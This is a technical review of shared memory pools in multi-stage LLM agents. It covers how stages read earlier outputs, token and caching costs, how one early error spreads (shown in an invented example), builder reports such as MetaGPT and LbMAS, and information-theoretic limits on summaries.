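# Shared memory pools in multi-stage LLM agents: what later stages gain from the full record and how errors spread through it

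## What a shared memory pool is and how stages use it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a short piece of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. A program calls an LLM by sending it a prompt, and the model writes its reply based on that prompt and what it learned in training. The prompt and reply together have to fit in the context window, which holds up to a million tokens on current Claude models and 200,000 on some others, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so if a reply should build on something the model wrote earlier, the program has to send that text again.

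An agent is a program that runs an LLM in a loop with tools. The model requests a web search or a calculation, the program runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and "workflow" for those in which code fixes the path in advance. Many working systems combine the two, with code fixing the order of the steps and the model choosing its own searches within a step.

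A stage is one such step, with its own instructions and output. A research agent might have stages for planning, search, analysis and writing. The same model may run all of them, or each may use a different one. Much of the literature calls each stage an "agent" and the whole a "multi-agent system", even when a single model runs every stage.

A shared memory pool is a common record that stages write their outputs to and later stages read from. It can be a growing list of messages, a file or a database. The design descends from the blackboard systems of the 1970s and 1980s, in which separate expert programs worked on one problem by reading and writing a common data structure. In *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, Nii (1986) identifies the first of these systems as Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that evolved between 1971 and 1976,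 and describes many later systems with a similar organisation.

With a shared pool, a later stage need not redo earlier work, and can go back to a detail that looked unimportant when an earlier stage wrote it down. But the pool also carries earlier mistakes. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, a position paper that treats agent memory the way engineers treat computer memory, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) write that shared pools make knowledge easy to reuse, but warn that without coordination agents overwrite each other or read stale information. Much of this happens because several agents write at the same time. Stages that run strictly one after another mostly avoid it, since each starts reading after the last has finished writing. Running in sequence doesn't stop an agent from writing something speculative or wrong to memory, a problem that two members of the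 same group raise in a companion post on Computer Architecture Today.

### A run, step by step

Take a system with full access to the pool and follow it from the start.

1. The task arrives. The program puts it at the top of the pool.
2. The program sends stage 1 the task and stage 1's instructions. The model replies, and the program appends the reply to the pool as entry 1.
3. For stage 2 the program builds a new prompt out of the task, entry 1 and stage 2's instructions. The reply becomes entry 2.
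4. Stage 3 gets the task, both entries and its own instructions, and so on down the line.
5. The last stage's output is the answer, which the program returns to the user.

"Reading the pool" therefore means that a program copies text into a prompt. The model can't see an entry that the program leaves out, unless the program also gives it a search tool for the pool. An entry that the program includes is just more text in the prompt, next to the task. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how systems supply models with context, reports that shared memories typically label each block with basic facts such as who added it, when, and what type of data it holds. A later stage can use such labels to identify which stage wrote an entry, but not which document the entry is based on or whether anyone checked a document at all.

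Designers also have to decide what counts as an entry. They can keep only a stage's finished output, or everything the stage did, including its tool calls and the pages they returned. Keeping everything preserves far more detail but makes the pool far longer.

### Which entries a stage sees

A stage's visibility rule determines which earlier outputs it sees. Under full-history reading, a stage sees every earlier output. Under predecessor-only reading, it sees only the previous stage's output. Under selective reading, it sees the entries that a schema, a search or a controller selects.

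Agents commonly read the full history by default. In the sequential pipelines of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, each agent receives everything the previous agent read and wrote. The previous agent's input already included everything before it, so the record accumulates even if no one designs a shared pool. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern in *Beyond Self-Talk*, their survey of agent communication, as a "one-by-one" strategy in which each agent responds after taking in all previous messages. They argue that it keeps the context clear but carries inaccuracies from early agents into every later step.

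A setting in the Microsoft toolkit switches a pipeline to predecessor-only reading. Microsoft recommends it for translation chains and progressive refinement, where a stage should transform the text it receives without influence from earlier turns. Read literally, the setting passes on only the previous agent's response, so from the second stage on, an agent doesn't see the original task unless the previous stage repeated it. Many designs therefore send the task to every stage as well, and the cost figures below assume that they do.

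Selective reading covers a wide range. Hua and colleagues list several grounds on which a system can pick entries:

- similarity in meaning to the current query, which a search over numerical representations of the text can measure
- logical dependency, where the system records which earlier steps each step relied on and follows those links back
- how recently or how often stages have used an entry

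They also describe blackboards divided into segments by topic or task, where each agent watches only the segments in its own field. All of these designs shorten the prompt, but they also add a component that can select the wrong content, and a stage has no direct sign that it is missing something it needs.

A handoff passes work from one stage to the next, either in full or as a summary, though even a "full history" is usually edited slightly. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a page on the company's toolkit for agents, uses the word for one agent delegating to another, such as a triage agent passing a customer to a refund agent. By default, the receiving agent sees the entire previous conversation, but a developer can add a filter, for example to remove all tool calls. UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, which documents the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing toolkit Inspect, describes a similar default, except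 that Inspect removes each agent's system message. This message holds the agent's standing instructions, which easily confuse other agents.

A handoff can also be narrow on purpose. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026), a test of privacy in agents that several people share, splits the final agent's work into two stages. A gathering stage collects the facts that bear on the task, and a decision stage receives only those facts. This split let the researchers measure leaks at the handoff. With a single stage, they could not have distinguished a model that mentions a private detail in order to dismiss it from one that passes it on.

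### One run or many

"Memory" can mean either a pool that lasts for one run or a store that a system keeps across runs. The pool starts with the task and ends with the answer, so if stage 1 writes something false, the error can affect only that run's answer unless somebody saves it. Gupta and colleagues describe memory in the second sense, as a component that keeps information for future tasks. They compare private memory that only one agent can read and write, a communal store open to every agent, and a hybrid of the two. A false entry in a communal store can turn up weeks later in a task unrelated to the one that produced it.

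A shared pool and long-term memory also differ in how text gets in. A pool usually takes whatever a stage outputs, in order. Hua and colleagues define long-term memory as a selection of items that score above a threshold for importance but are no longer immediately relevant, often after the system has compressed or abstracted them. That processing is another point at which a statement can change or lose its qualifications.

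Yu and colleagues observe that most real systems combine local working memory with a few shared artefacts. They also find that existing frameworks leave the rules of access under-specified, including whether one agent may read another's long-term memory, whether access includes writing, and whether the unit of access is a document, a chunk or a single record.

### What reading costs

Context load is the number of tokens a model must read to produce an output. It is easy to calculate for a simple pipeline with *n* stages, a task of *q* tokens and outputs of *o* tokens each.

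Under full-history reading, stage *k* reads the task and the *k* − 1 outputs before it, which is *q* + (*k* − 1)*o* tokens. Adding this up over all stages gives

total = *nq* + *o* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Under predecessor-only reading, every stage after the first reads the task and one output, so

total = *nq* + *o*(*n* − 1).

With six stages, a task of 1,000 tokens and outputs of 2,000 tokens, the loads are as follows.

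| Stage | Full-history reading | Predecessor-only reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 11,000 | 3,000 |
| Whole run | 36,000 | 16,000 |

The first total grows with the square of the number of stages, and the second grows linearly. At twelve stages of the same size, full-history reading takes 144,000 tokens, compared with 34,000 for the second method. The total for selective reading depends on the limit the designer sets. If no stage may read more than *m* tokens from the pool, the total is at most *nq* + *m*(*n* − 1), plus any tokens used to make the selection.

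None of these numbers comes near a million-token window, but they grow much larger when the pool keeps raw tool results. Suppose each of the six stages adds 50,000 tokens of web pages and notes. The last stage then reads 251,000 tokens, more than a 200,000-token window can hold. Together, the six stages read 756,000 tokens, compared with 256,000 under predecessor-only reading. The formulas leave out each stage's own instructions and tool definitions, which add the same amount under either rule. They also leave out any rereading within a stage as it loops through its tools.

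A longer record costs more to process and also affects how well models use what they read. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

### What caching changes

Prompt caching removes much of this cost. Before writing anything, a model computes intermediate values for every token in the prompt, which it uses to process later tokens. A provider can save these values for the start of a prompt, called its prefix, and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. On its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to save a prefix for at least 30 minutes, and a tenth or a twentieth of the normal price to reuse it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists similar rates of 1.25 times the normal price to save a prefix for five minutes, and between a tenth and a fortieth to reuse it, depending on the model.

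Prompt caching works well with a pool that grows only at the end, because each stage's prompt begins with the whole of the previous stage's pool. In the six-stage example, 25,000 of the 36,000 tokens are repeats and 11,000 are new. At Claude Opus 5.5 rates, saving a token costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price and reusing one costs 0.05 times. If every stage saves its new text, the run costs as much as 15,000 ordinary input tokens, slightly less than the 16,000 for predecessor-only reading without a cache. Caching lowers the cost of predecessor-only reading to about 11,500, a smaller saving because only the task repeats. The shared pool therefore uses more than twice as many tokens as predecessor-only reading but, when both are cached, costs roughly 1.3 times as much.

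The saving from caching depends on the order of the prompt. The cache matches prompts from the first token, so nothing after the first difference can be reused. Anthropic's cache covers tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages, and a change at one level invalidates that level and all that follow. Developers often put a stage's role in the system prompt, such as "You are the planner" or "You are the fact-checker". The prompts then differ near the top, so the provider has to process the entire pool again at every stage, even though the pool hasn't changed. Developers can avoid this by putting the shared text first, ending the cached section there, and adding the stage-specific instructions afterwards. OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onwards do some of this automatically, placing the request's top-level instructions after the input and billing them at the full rate each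 time.

Several common design choices also break the match. Giving each stage its own tools breaks it because tool definitions come first in the prompt. Switching models between stages breaks it too, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, a page about the company's coding agent, warns that a switch triggers a slow uncached turn. Replacing old entries with a summary changes the prefix from that point on, though the shorter prompt may still be cheaper overall. The five-minute lifetime of Anthropic's default cache starts when a request begins, so a stage that runs for six minutes can leave nothing for the next stage to reuse.

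Caching lowers the price of input tokens but doesn't shorten the context. Cached tokens still occupy the window, and according to OpenAI's guide, caching does not change how the model generates its output. The sixth stage still receives all 11,000 tokens, including any errors in them.

### An invented example: the wrong founder

The following example, including its names, is invented to show how a single error can spread through a pool. A user asks a four-stage agent what year the university attended by the founder of Tarn Optics was established. The founder is Martin Hale, a physicist who studied at Aldbourne University, which was established in 1891. An architect also named Martin Hale has more web pages about him.

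| Stage | What it writes to the pool | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the founder | The founder of Tarn Optics is Martin Hale, the architect. | No |
| 2. Find the university | Martin Hale, the architect, attended Westmere University. | Yes |
| 3. Find the year | Westmere University opened in 1962. | Yes |
| 4. Review and answer | The entries are consistent. The answer is 1962. | Consistent, yes. The answer is wrong. |

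Stages 2 and 3 each find a real page and report it accurately. Stage 4 looks for contradictions and correctly finds none.

The second and third entries in the pool add no support for 1962, because both depend on the first. Stage 2 looked up the architect because the architect was in entry 1, and stage 3 looked up Westmere because of entry 2. If stage 1 had picked the physicist, the later entries would have been just as consistent with 1891. Consistency is equally likely whether the first entry is right or wrong, so it should not change anyone's confidence in that entry.

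Suppose the system handles 1,000 questions of this kind. Stage 1 picks the wrong person in 100 of them, and the later stages make no errors of their own. All 1,000 pools pass the consistency review, so the review uses tokens without removing any errors, and 100 of the final answers are based on the wrong person.

A check directly after stage 1 could test whether a source about Tarn Optics describes its founder as this Martin Hale, the architect. If the check passes 95% of correct identifications and 5% of wrong ones, 855 of the 900 correct runs pass and 45 raise a false alarm. Of the 100 wrong runs, 5 pass. Among the runs that go forward, the share with the wrong person drops from 10% to about 0.6%. *Building effective agents* uses the word "gate" for a programmatic check between steps, and this would be one. A gate that tested only whether entry 1 contains a name in the right format would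 not catch the error.

The check has to test the link between the person and the company. Opening Westmere's website would confirm the year, and going back to the architect's biography would confirm the degree, but neither would test that link. Anthropic advises that agents get "ground truth" from their environment at each step, for instance from tool results. Stages 2 and 3 did that, but the pages they found were accurate about somebody else.

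Rerunning stages 2 to 4, even with a better model, doesn't help either as long as they take entry 1 as given. Rerunning stage 1 could help if its prompt leaves out entry 1. If the second attempt returns the physicist, the disagreement exposes the problem. But if both attempts rely on the same search engine, which ranks the architect first, they may well make the same mistake.

In this example, stage 4 has a better chance of noticing the error if it can read the full pool. Under predecessor-only reading, it would see only the question and the sentence about Westmere opening in 1962. Neither mentions a person, so nothing in them would point to the error. With the full pool, it can see the word "architect" next to the name of an optics company, which is odd enough to prompt another search. Whether a model would follow up a clue like that when three tidy entries suggest the work is finished needs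 to be tested.

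## Reports from the builders of shared-pool systems

People who build multi-stage agents broadly agree that later stages need some of the earlier work, but some have those stages read the full history and others have them read only selected parts. Their reports explain these choices in detail, but most of their tests compare complete systems with each other, which makes it hard to tell what the shared pool contributes.

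### MetaGPT: a pool with subscriptions

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated software company that turns a user's request into a program. Its stages run in order, and each has a job title and writes a fixed type of document.

1. The Product Manager reads the request and writes a requirements document.
2. The Architect turns the requirements into a system design, which lists the files, data structures and interfaces and includes a diagram of how the parts interact.
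3. The Project Manager divides the design into tasks.
4. The Engineer writes the code, using the requirements and the design.
5. The QA Engineer writes tests.

All of these documents go into a shared message pool, where any stage can look them up. By default, a stage follows only the documents relevant to its role and starts work once it has everything it depends on. The Architect, for example, follows the requirements document and mostly ignores the QA Engineer's output. Because a schema selects what each stage reads, nothing has to be removed from the pool.

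Agents write in fixed formats because free conversation can distort information, as in a game of telephone. They subscribe to the messages they need, since receiving everything could overload them with irrelevant detail. The Engineer also runs its own code. If a test fails, it checks the failure against the requirements, the design and earlier messages, then tries again, up to three times.

With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the short Python problems in HumanEval and 87.7% of those in MBPP on the first attempt, both record scores in 2023. On seven small software projects, the team also compared MetaGPT with ChatDev, an earlier system whose agents work through dialogue.

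| Average per project | ChatDev | MetaGPT, code not run | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability, from 1 (fails) to 4 (flawless) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Manual corrections needed | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Tokens used | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code written | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |

Most of the gain in executability appeared before the Engineer ran any code, so it could come from the pool, the document formats, the roles or some mix of them. The number of manual corrections barely fell until the Engineer ran its code. Hong and colleagues also report that MetaGPT used half as many tokens per line of code as ChatDev, but a system can score better on this measure by writing longer programs.

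The researchers also tested removing roles on two tasks. An Engineer working alone scored 1.0 for executability, and a team of four without the QA Engineer scored 4.0. But each extra role adds a model call as well as a document, so the test can't separate the value of sharing documents from the value of writing them. Testing the subscriptions would mean keeping every role and document and changing only what each role reads.

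### LbMAS: everything on one board

LbMAS, the system Han and Zhang (2025) present in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, comes much closer to full-history reading. It applies the older blackboard design to LLMs. Its agents have no memories of their own and communicate only through the board.

1. A generator reads the question and invents several experts suited to it. They join five standing agents: a planner, a critic, a decider, a conflict-resolver and a cleaner. The program assigns each agent one of two models at random, Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen-2.5-72B.
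2. A control unit, which is also an LLM, reads the question, the board and a short description of each agent. It picks the agents for the next round.
3. Each of these agents receives the whole board as its prompt. The program posts the reply before running the next agent, so agents later in the round can read it.
4. The rounds continue until the decider gives an answer, or for at most four rounds.

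The decider judges whether the board holds enough to answer the question. The critic points out errors and asks the agents responsible to reconsider. The conflict-resolver looks for messages that contradict each other and names the agents that wrote them. Those agents discuss the conflict in a private part of the board, then each posts a new public message. The cleaner deletes useless or redundant messages, which shortens every later prompt. An agent therefore sees everything except deleted messages and other agents' private discussions.

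If the decider never gives an answer, every agent proposes one and the program picks the answer most similar to the rest. These votes aren't independent, because all the agents have read the same board. Similarly, the conflict-resolver would have found nothing to resolve in the Tarn Optics example.

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six sets of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions. The table compares it with other multi-agent systems and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which one model reasons step by step. The token counts are for 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.

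| Method | Average score, six sets (%) | MATH score (%) | Tokens on MATH (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, Llama | 74.6 | 62.2 | not given |
| Chain of thought, Qwen | 80.1 | 76.4 | not given |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 72.4 | 60.4 | 8.3 |
| MultiPersona | 77.0 | 65.8 | 2.2 |
| ChatEval | 80.6 | 70.2 | 5.5 |
| LbMAS | 81.7 | 72.8 | 4.7 |

The paper reports an average lead of 4.33 points over chain of thought across the two models, but the lead over Qwen alone is 1.6 points, and on MATH Qwen alone does better than LbMAS. The MATH results depended heavily on which model the agents used. When every agent ran on Qwen, LbMAS scored 78.6%, 2.2 points above Qwen alone. When every agent ran on Llama, it scored 58.4%, 3.8 points below Llama alone.

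LbMAS used about 9,400 tokens per MATH problem and had the second-lowest total of the seven multi-agent systems compared. Three of the other systems first search for a good workflow, and their totals include that search. Once they had a workflow, two of them, AFlow and GPTSwarm, answered the questions with about 2.1 and 3.0 million tokens, both less than LbMAS used. LbMAS may therefore use fewer tokens than these two for a one-off batch of questions, but more for a workflow that runs every day.

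In one experiment, Han and Zhang removed the control unit and let the agents decide whether to respond. Token use rose to between 2.9 and 4.5 times its former level, while accuracy changed by at most about half a point. In another, they had the cleaner mark redundant messages instead of deleting them, and scores fell by 0.8 points on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), 0.5 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 1.6 on MATH.

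Removing the cleaner agent is the more interesting experiment here because it changes what the other agents read and leaves the rest of the system alone. However, the resulting drops in score are small enough to be due to chance. When Han and Zhang raised the limit on rounds from six to eight, the MATH score rose from 71.6% to 74.8%, although the average number of rounds hardly changed (3.34 and 3.35). Since a change that barely affected the runs came with a 3.2-point difference, a 1.6-point drop is weak evidence that deletion helps. Han and Zhang list a comparison between a shared pool and separate agent memories as future work.

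### A cybersecurity pipeline that lost its client's profile

In *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe trying two other designs before adopting a shared pool to produce security assessments for small companies. They first gave a single model the whole job, but its reports contradicted themselves from one section to the next. They then split the work into stages, each of which read only the output of the stage before it. The company's profile was lost before the recommendation stage ran, and that stage suggested measures the company clearly couldn't carry out.

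Their fix was a shared context that every agent can read and write. The final design has six agents.

1. Risk Intake turns a questionnaire into a profile of the company, covering its size, industry, systems and legal duties. Its instructions are to flag anything ambiguous instead of guessing.
2. Threat Modeling and Control Assessment both work from the profile. They run at the same time, so neither uses the other's output.
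3. Risk Scoring combines their findings into a list of risks, with a likelihood and an impact for each.
4. Mitigation Recommendation rereads the profile, then writes a plan.
5. Report Synthesis writes the final report and looks for contradictions.

Each agent is a function that receives JSON (a standard data format with named fields), calls a model on the company's own machine and writes a JSON object back. A later stage can then read a field such as a risk score without interpreting a paragraph.

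The team writes that this change "did more for output quality than anything else we tried", but adds that they observed this during development, not in a controlled test. Their account convincingly explains why predecessor-only reading failed. It is a weaker argument for a full pool, because the recommendation stage lacked one particular entry, the profile. Sending it that entry directly, which would be selective reading, might have worked as well. The team also told that stage to reread the profile before writing anything, so the instruction could have contributed as much to the improvement as the access did.

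In the main evaluation, the pipeline assessed a real US health-data company with 15 employees. Three certified security practitioners assessed the same company independently, taking about 16 hours each, compared with just under 15 minutes for the pipeline. Its severity ratings matched theirs in 18 of 21 comparisons, and the team credits it with finding 12 of the 13 risks that at least one practitioner raised. The severity figure is hard to interpret because the 21 comparisons pair seven risks with three practitioners, but the practitioners had raised those risks themselves in only 17 of the pairs. The team also didn't measure how often the practitioners agreed with each other. The evaluation had no predecessor-only pipeline for comparison, so it didn't measure what the shared context added.

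On a smaller graphics card, the pipeline completed none of its 30 runs. The context window there defaulted to 4,096 tokens, and the shared context exceeded it by the third or fourth agent. For example, with a 1,000-token questionnaire and outputs of 800 tokens each, the fourth stage in a simple sequence would need 4,200 tokens for its input and reply, before counting its instructions. Single-agent runs on the same card all finished, since each needed only one call. The problem didn't appear in the first evaluation because the window there was 128,000 tokens.

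The pipeline also checks its references to security standards against a stored copy and sends any unmatched ones to a person. This check caught seven invented identifiers during the main evaluation. The profile has no similar check, and Gupta, Kumar and colleagues warn that a company that overstates its defences will get an optimistic assessment, because the agents don't challenge inconsistent answers as human assessors do.

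### "Thinking Before Thinking": an index of titles

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta in which workers attempt the task and a controller decides what they should do next. The system stores every worker output in memory as an artifact with an identifier, a title and a full text. The controller can add its own notes, such as a warning that an earlier proof never established its first step.

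The controller works in cycles of four steps. Each step starts with a fresh context containing the task and an index of artifact titles, and can open any of them in full.

1. Assess reads the new worker outputs in full, along with the previous summary of the run, and writes an updated summary.
2. Propose uses the summary to list possible next moves.
3. Evaluate weighs them against the remaining budget and recommends which to pursue.
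4. Dispatch writes an instruction for each worker and attaches the full text of the artifacts chosen for it. To end the run, it submits an artifact already in memory.

A worker receives the task, its instruction and those artifacts, but not the index or the controller's summary. It is told in its prompt that earlier attempts may be wrong and that it should read them critically. In coding tasks workers also share a file system, so they can pick up earlier work that the controller never sent them.

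The system keeps a lineage record of which artifacts it gave to each worker. This record can show that a worker received a faulty proof, but not that the worker relied on the faulty line. The index is also limited, because after reading an output once, the controller has only the title and its own summary for judging whether to reopen the text. If an entry were titled "Founder of Tarn Optics identified", the controller would have no reason to look again and notice the word "architect".

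The team tested the design with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on four benchmarks: mathematical proofs, visual puzzles, long chains of reasoning, and ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. The main baseline, a "Direct Control Agent", used the same workers but made each decision in a single call over the full history. The four-step controller scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.4 to 9.2 points.

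This comes fairly close to comparing selective with full-history reading, but only for the controller. In both systems the controller chooses what the workers read, so the results can't show whether workers would do better with the full record. Even for the controller, several things change at once, and Dahal and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the four steps, the short summary and the access to memory.

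The agents also differed in how many model calls they used. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the Direct Control Agent stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls, whereas the four-step controller used nearly all of its allowance with every model. More calls are only part of the explanation. With Opus 4.8, the Direct Control Agent doubled its calls as its allowance grew from 400 to 1,200, but gained only 2.6 points. The four-step design did worse at the 400-call allowance with Opus 4.8, scoring 56.6% against 62.7% for direct control.

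The team suspects that a long history held the Direct Control Agent back, but didn't test this. On the longest proof runs with Opus 4.8, that history passed a million characters, while the four-step controller's summary stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands. With a short summary, though, a wrong assessment can mislead later cycles, and useful work can sit in memory unread. On chess problems, the four-step design did worse than direct control, apparently because extra checking sometimes cast doubt on a correct answer.

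### The dispute of June 2025

In June 2025, Cognition and Anthropic published advice that seemed to conflict. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, called its post "Don't Build Multi-Agents", and Anthropic called its post "How we built our multi-agent research system".

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, based his case against multi-agent systems on two principles, according to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of his post. The first is that agents should share full traces, the whole record of what each one did, because a short message leaves out decisions that affect the next agent's work. The second is that every action involves unstated decisions. Yan's example was a clone of the game Flappy Bird. As harryfloyd retells it in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, two agents built separate parts without seeing each other's work, and the parts didn't fit. Giving both agents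 the full task didn't fix this, since neither could see what the other was deciding.

Cognition therefore recommended doing the work in a single sequence, with a specially trained model to compress the history once it gets long. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), which covers a later session with Yan, compares splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone. MetaGPT's builders had used the same comparison to argue for fixed document formats, whereas Cognition's answer was to pass on everything.

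Anthropic's research system has a lead agent that divides a question among subagents, each working in its own context. The subagents save their output to files, according to *Context Engineering*, a guide to such designs. A discussion on Arize's community forum, *evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. It also quotes Anthropic's estimate that agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. A multi-agent system would therefore use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so some of the 90.2% gain may come from the extra tokens rather than from keeping the contexts separate.

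LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) suggests that the two posts can be reconciled because systems that mainly read are easier to split up than systems that mainly write. Programmers working on the same game have to keep track of each other's work, which subagents looking up separate facts usually don't need to do. This seems right to a point, although research tasks can also depend on one another. If the lead agent tells three subagents to investigate the wrong Martin Hale, keeping their contexts separate won't stop the error from reaching all three.

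Cognition softened its position in April 2026. Cognition (2026) announced that Devin now used a few multi-agent flows, and the company's blog describes the kind that works as one "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", as Cognition puts it. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists three patterns:

- a separate agent reviews the code that another has written
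- a small, fast model asks a larger one for help with hard problems
- a managing agent delegates parts of a large task

Cognition's review pattern is the biggest departure from its 2025 advice to share full traces, because the agent checking the code doesn't see the coder's history. The blog gu-log reports that this reviewer starts with a clean context and finds about two bugs per proposed code change, 58% of them severe. Withholding the history makes sense if a reviewer who reads the coder's reasoning is likely to accept it. The bug counts don't test this, because the blog gives no comparable figure for a reviewer that reads the full trace.

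Anthropic's position seems to have changed less. The June 2025 post already recommended multiple agents only for tasks that split into parallel parts, exceed one context window or need many complex tools. A later guide, as gu-log summarises it, gives three reasons to use several agents: parallel work, specialisation, and keeping irrelevant material from building up in one context. Both companies now recommend multiple agents for particular kinds of work and see cases where an agent should not read everything.

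### Separating the pool from the rest of the system

Builders want a system that works, so it makes sense for them to change several things at once. But their before-and-after comparisons then favour the final version, which has usually had the most attention. The cybersecurity team, for instance, spent more rounds of prompt-writing on the risk-scoring agent than on everything else combined, and some of that effort might have improved the pipeline they abandoned.

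A fair test of the pool would keep the stages, models, prompts and number of calls fixed and change only which parts of the record each stage can see. It would also need repeated runs, because a gap of one or two points can easily be noise.

Failures are easier to learn from because their causes can be clear without a control group. For example, a growing record overflowed a small context window, and a stage without the client's profile couldn't take the client's budget into account. These cases show that each problem can happen, but not how often.

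The builders mostly offer warnings about the spread of errors and safeguards against it. MetaGPT's builders wanted to reduce "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent's false statement leads to others, but they measured the quality of the finished code and didn't trace individual false statements. LbMAS has a critic to catch mistakes, but its benchmark scores don't measure how many mistakes the critic caught or how many true statements it persuaded other agents to abandon.

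## Theory of what the full record is worth and what its length costs

Theorists can easily change what one stage reads while keeping the rest of the system fixed, which the builders' tests rarely did. Those who have done this disagree. Some calculate what a summary loses and conclude that the last stage should read the full record. Others count the mistakes a model makes as its context grows and conclude that a short handoff is often better. Most of the disagreement is about whether the model makes full use of a long context.

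### Why a summary can't hold more than its source

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a task and *C* the full record. *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains after reading *C*, and the mutual information

*I*(*Y*; *C*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

is the amount by which reading *C* reduces it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A choice between two equally likely answers holds log 2 nats of uncertainty, or about 0.69.

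Now let *M* be a summary written from *C* and nothing else. Its only connection to the answer runs through the record, as in the chain *Y* → *C* → *M*. The data processing inequality then states that

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*).

The two sides are equal when the summary keeps everything in the record that bears on the answer. In the Tarn Optics example, a handoff that kept the name "Martin Hale" but dropped "the architect" would lose the one clue that something was wrong. The next stage couldn't recover that clue by reasoning over the handoff alone. It could find the clue by searching the web again, but that would bring in new information.

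In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use this inequality to argue for a single agent that sees everything. Their proof starts from the best possible way of answering from the messages *M*. A reader who has *C* can write the same messages and answer from them in the same way, making exactly as many errors. The best way of answering from *C* is therefore at least as good as the best way of answering from *M*.

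*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends the argument to any network of stages without loops. It compares the network with a central "Bayes decision maker", an ideal reasoner that weighs all the evidence correctly and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. If no stage brings in outside information, the network can't beat the central reasoner. For example, a critic that rereads the same documents adds no information the central reasoner lacked. A stage that runs a new search does add information, but a central reasoner given the same results would benefit too.

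Ao and colleagues also put a size on the loss. When the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, a summary costs *I*(*Y*; *C* | *M*), the information about the answer that is in the record but not in the summary. If each stage writes its message only from the previous one, the losses add up:

*I*(*Y*; *C* | *M*₁) + *I*(*Y*; *M*₁ | *M*₂) + *I*(*Y*; *M*₂ | *M*₃) + …

No term is negative, so later stages can't win back what an earlier handoff lost.

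For a shared pool, this means that an ideal reader can't do worse with the full history than with only the predecessor's output. But a pool that holds only finished outputs is already a summary. It leaves out web pages the stages saw and reasoning they did, which by the same logic could also help an ideal reader.

### What summaries lose in tests

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give a case where sensible reports are worthless. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, so each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the order and the delivery match. Combining the reports still gives 50%, whereas sharing the connector types shows whether they match. The reports therefore lose all log 2 nats of information about the match.

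In a larger version with 60 combinations of orders and products, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44, and forwarding the underlying specifications gave it in all 60. Chu and Shen then built nine tasks in which probability reports should lose different amounts of information. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, the measured penalty was always within 0.020 nats of the theoretical one. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B deviated more, partly because it misjudged probabilities.

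Ao and colleagues tested relays on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own, but only 41.2% in a two-stage relay, 43.5% with three stages and 22.5% with five, when guessing would give 25%. This was a harsh form of predecessor-only reading, because only the first stage saw the question and the answer options, and in the three-stage relay it was told to analyse the question without answering it. Many pipelines send the task to every stage, so they should lose much less accuracy. The format of the messages also affected accuracy. On 50 of the questions, a three-stage relay scored 58.1% when it passed prose and 75.2% when it passed a probability for each option.

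A summary is hardest to write when nobody knows what it will be used for. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) study compaction, in which an agent replaces a long history with a shorter text. They prove that the minimum size of this text equals the one-way communication complexity, which is the length of the shortest message that lets a recipient answer a question the sender hasn't seen, within a given error rate. Each further compaction works from the previous compacted text, so it can lose more information but can't recover any.

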